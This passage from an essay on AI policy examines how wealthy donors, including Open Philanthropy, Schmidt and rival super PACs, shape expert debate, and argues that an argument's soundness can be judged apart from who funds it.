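Donors tend to choose people who already agree with them. This is one of the main ways funding works, and looking only for advice that changed after a payment would miss it. Schmidt hired people who had worked for his commission, and Open Philanthropy had no need to convert a researcher who already favoured export controls. An individual expert can therefore be honest while the funding still shapes the debate, because donors also decide which sincere opinions come with a salary, a research staff and a desk in a congressional office.

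Rich donors do not all want the same thing, however. The American Prospect (2026) describes Leading the Future and Jobs and Democracy PAC, a super PAC associated with Anthropic, as "at daggers drawn". Each camp also accuses the other of manufacturing public opinion. According to Fortune (2025), David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Donald Trump, blamed distrust of AI on a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by Moskovitz and other wealthy donors. In the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) made a similar charge against groups that warn of AI's dangers. Fang's method of inferring motives from funding can be used equally well against both sides, which is a reason to be wary of using it to decide who is right.

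But rival donors don't necessarily offset each other's influence. They can compete over state laws or chip exports while people without a rich backer go unheard on both. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of AI coverage in The New York Times in which 67% of quotations came from representatives of tech companies and 6% from civil society. Those figures don't show that donations caused the imbalance, but they give reason to doubt that competition among the rich produces a balanced debate.

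An argument can be sound no matter who pays for it. If CSET publishes data on which countries make chipmaking equipment, other researchers can check the data without knowing anything about Moskovitz. O'Brien's letter relied more on the signers' authority, so the payment to his firm was relevant to how much Congress should have trusted it. The influencers' posts depended even more on trust. A mother's worry about her children's data may be reasonable, but viewers will judge it differently if they know an AI lobbying group wrote the script.
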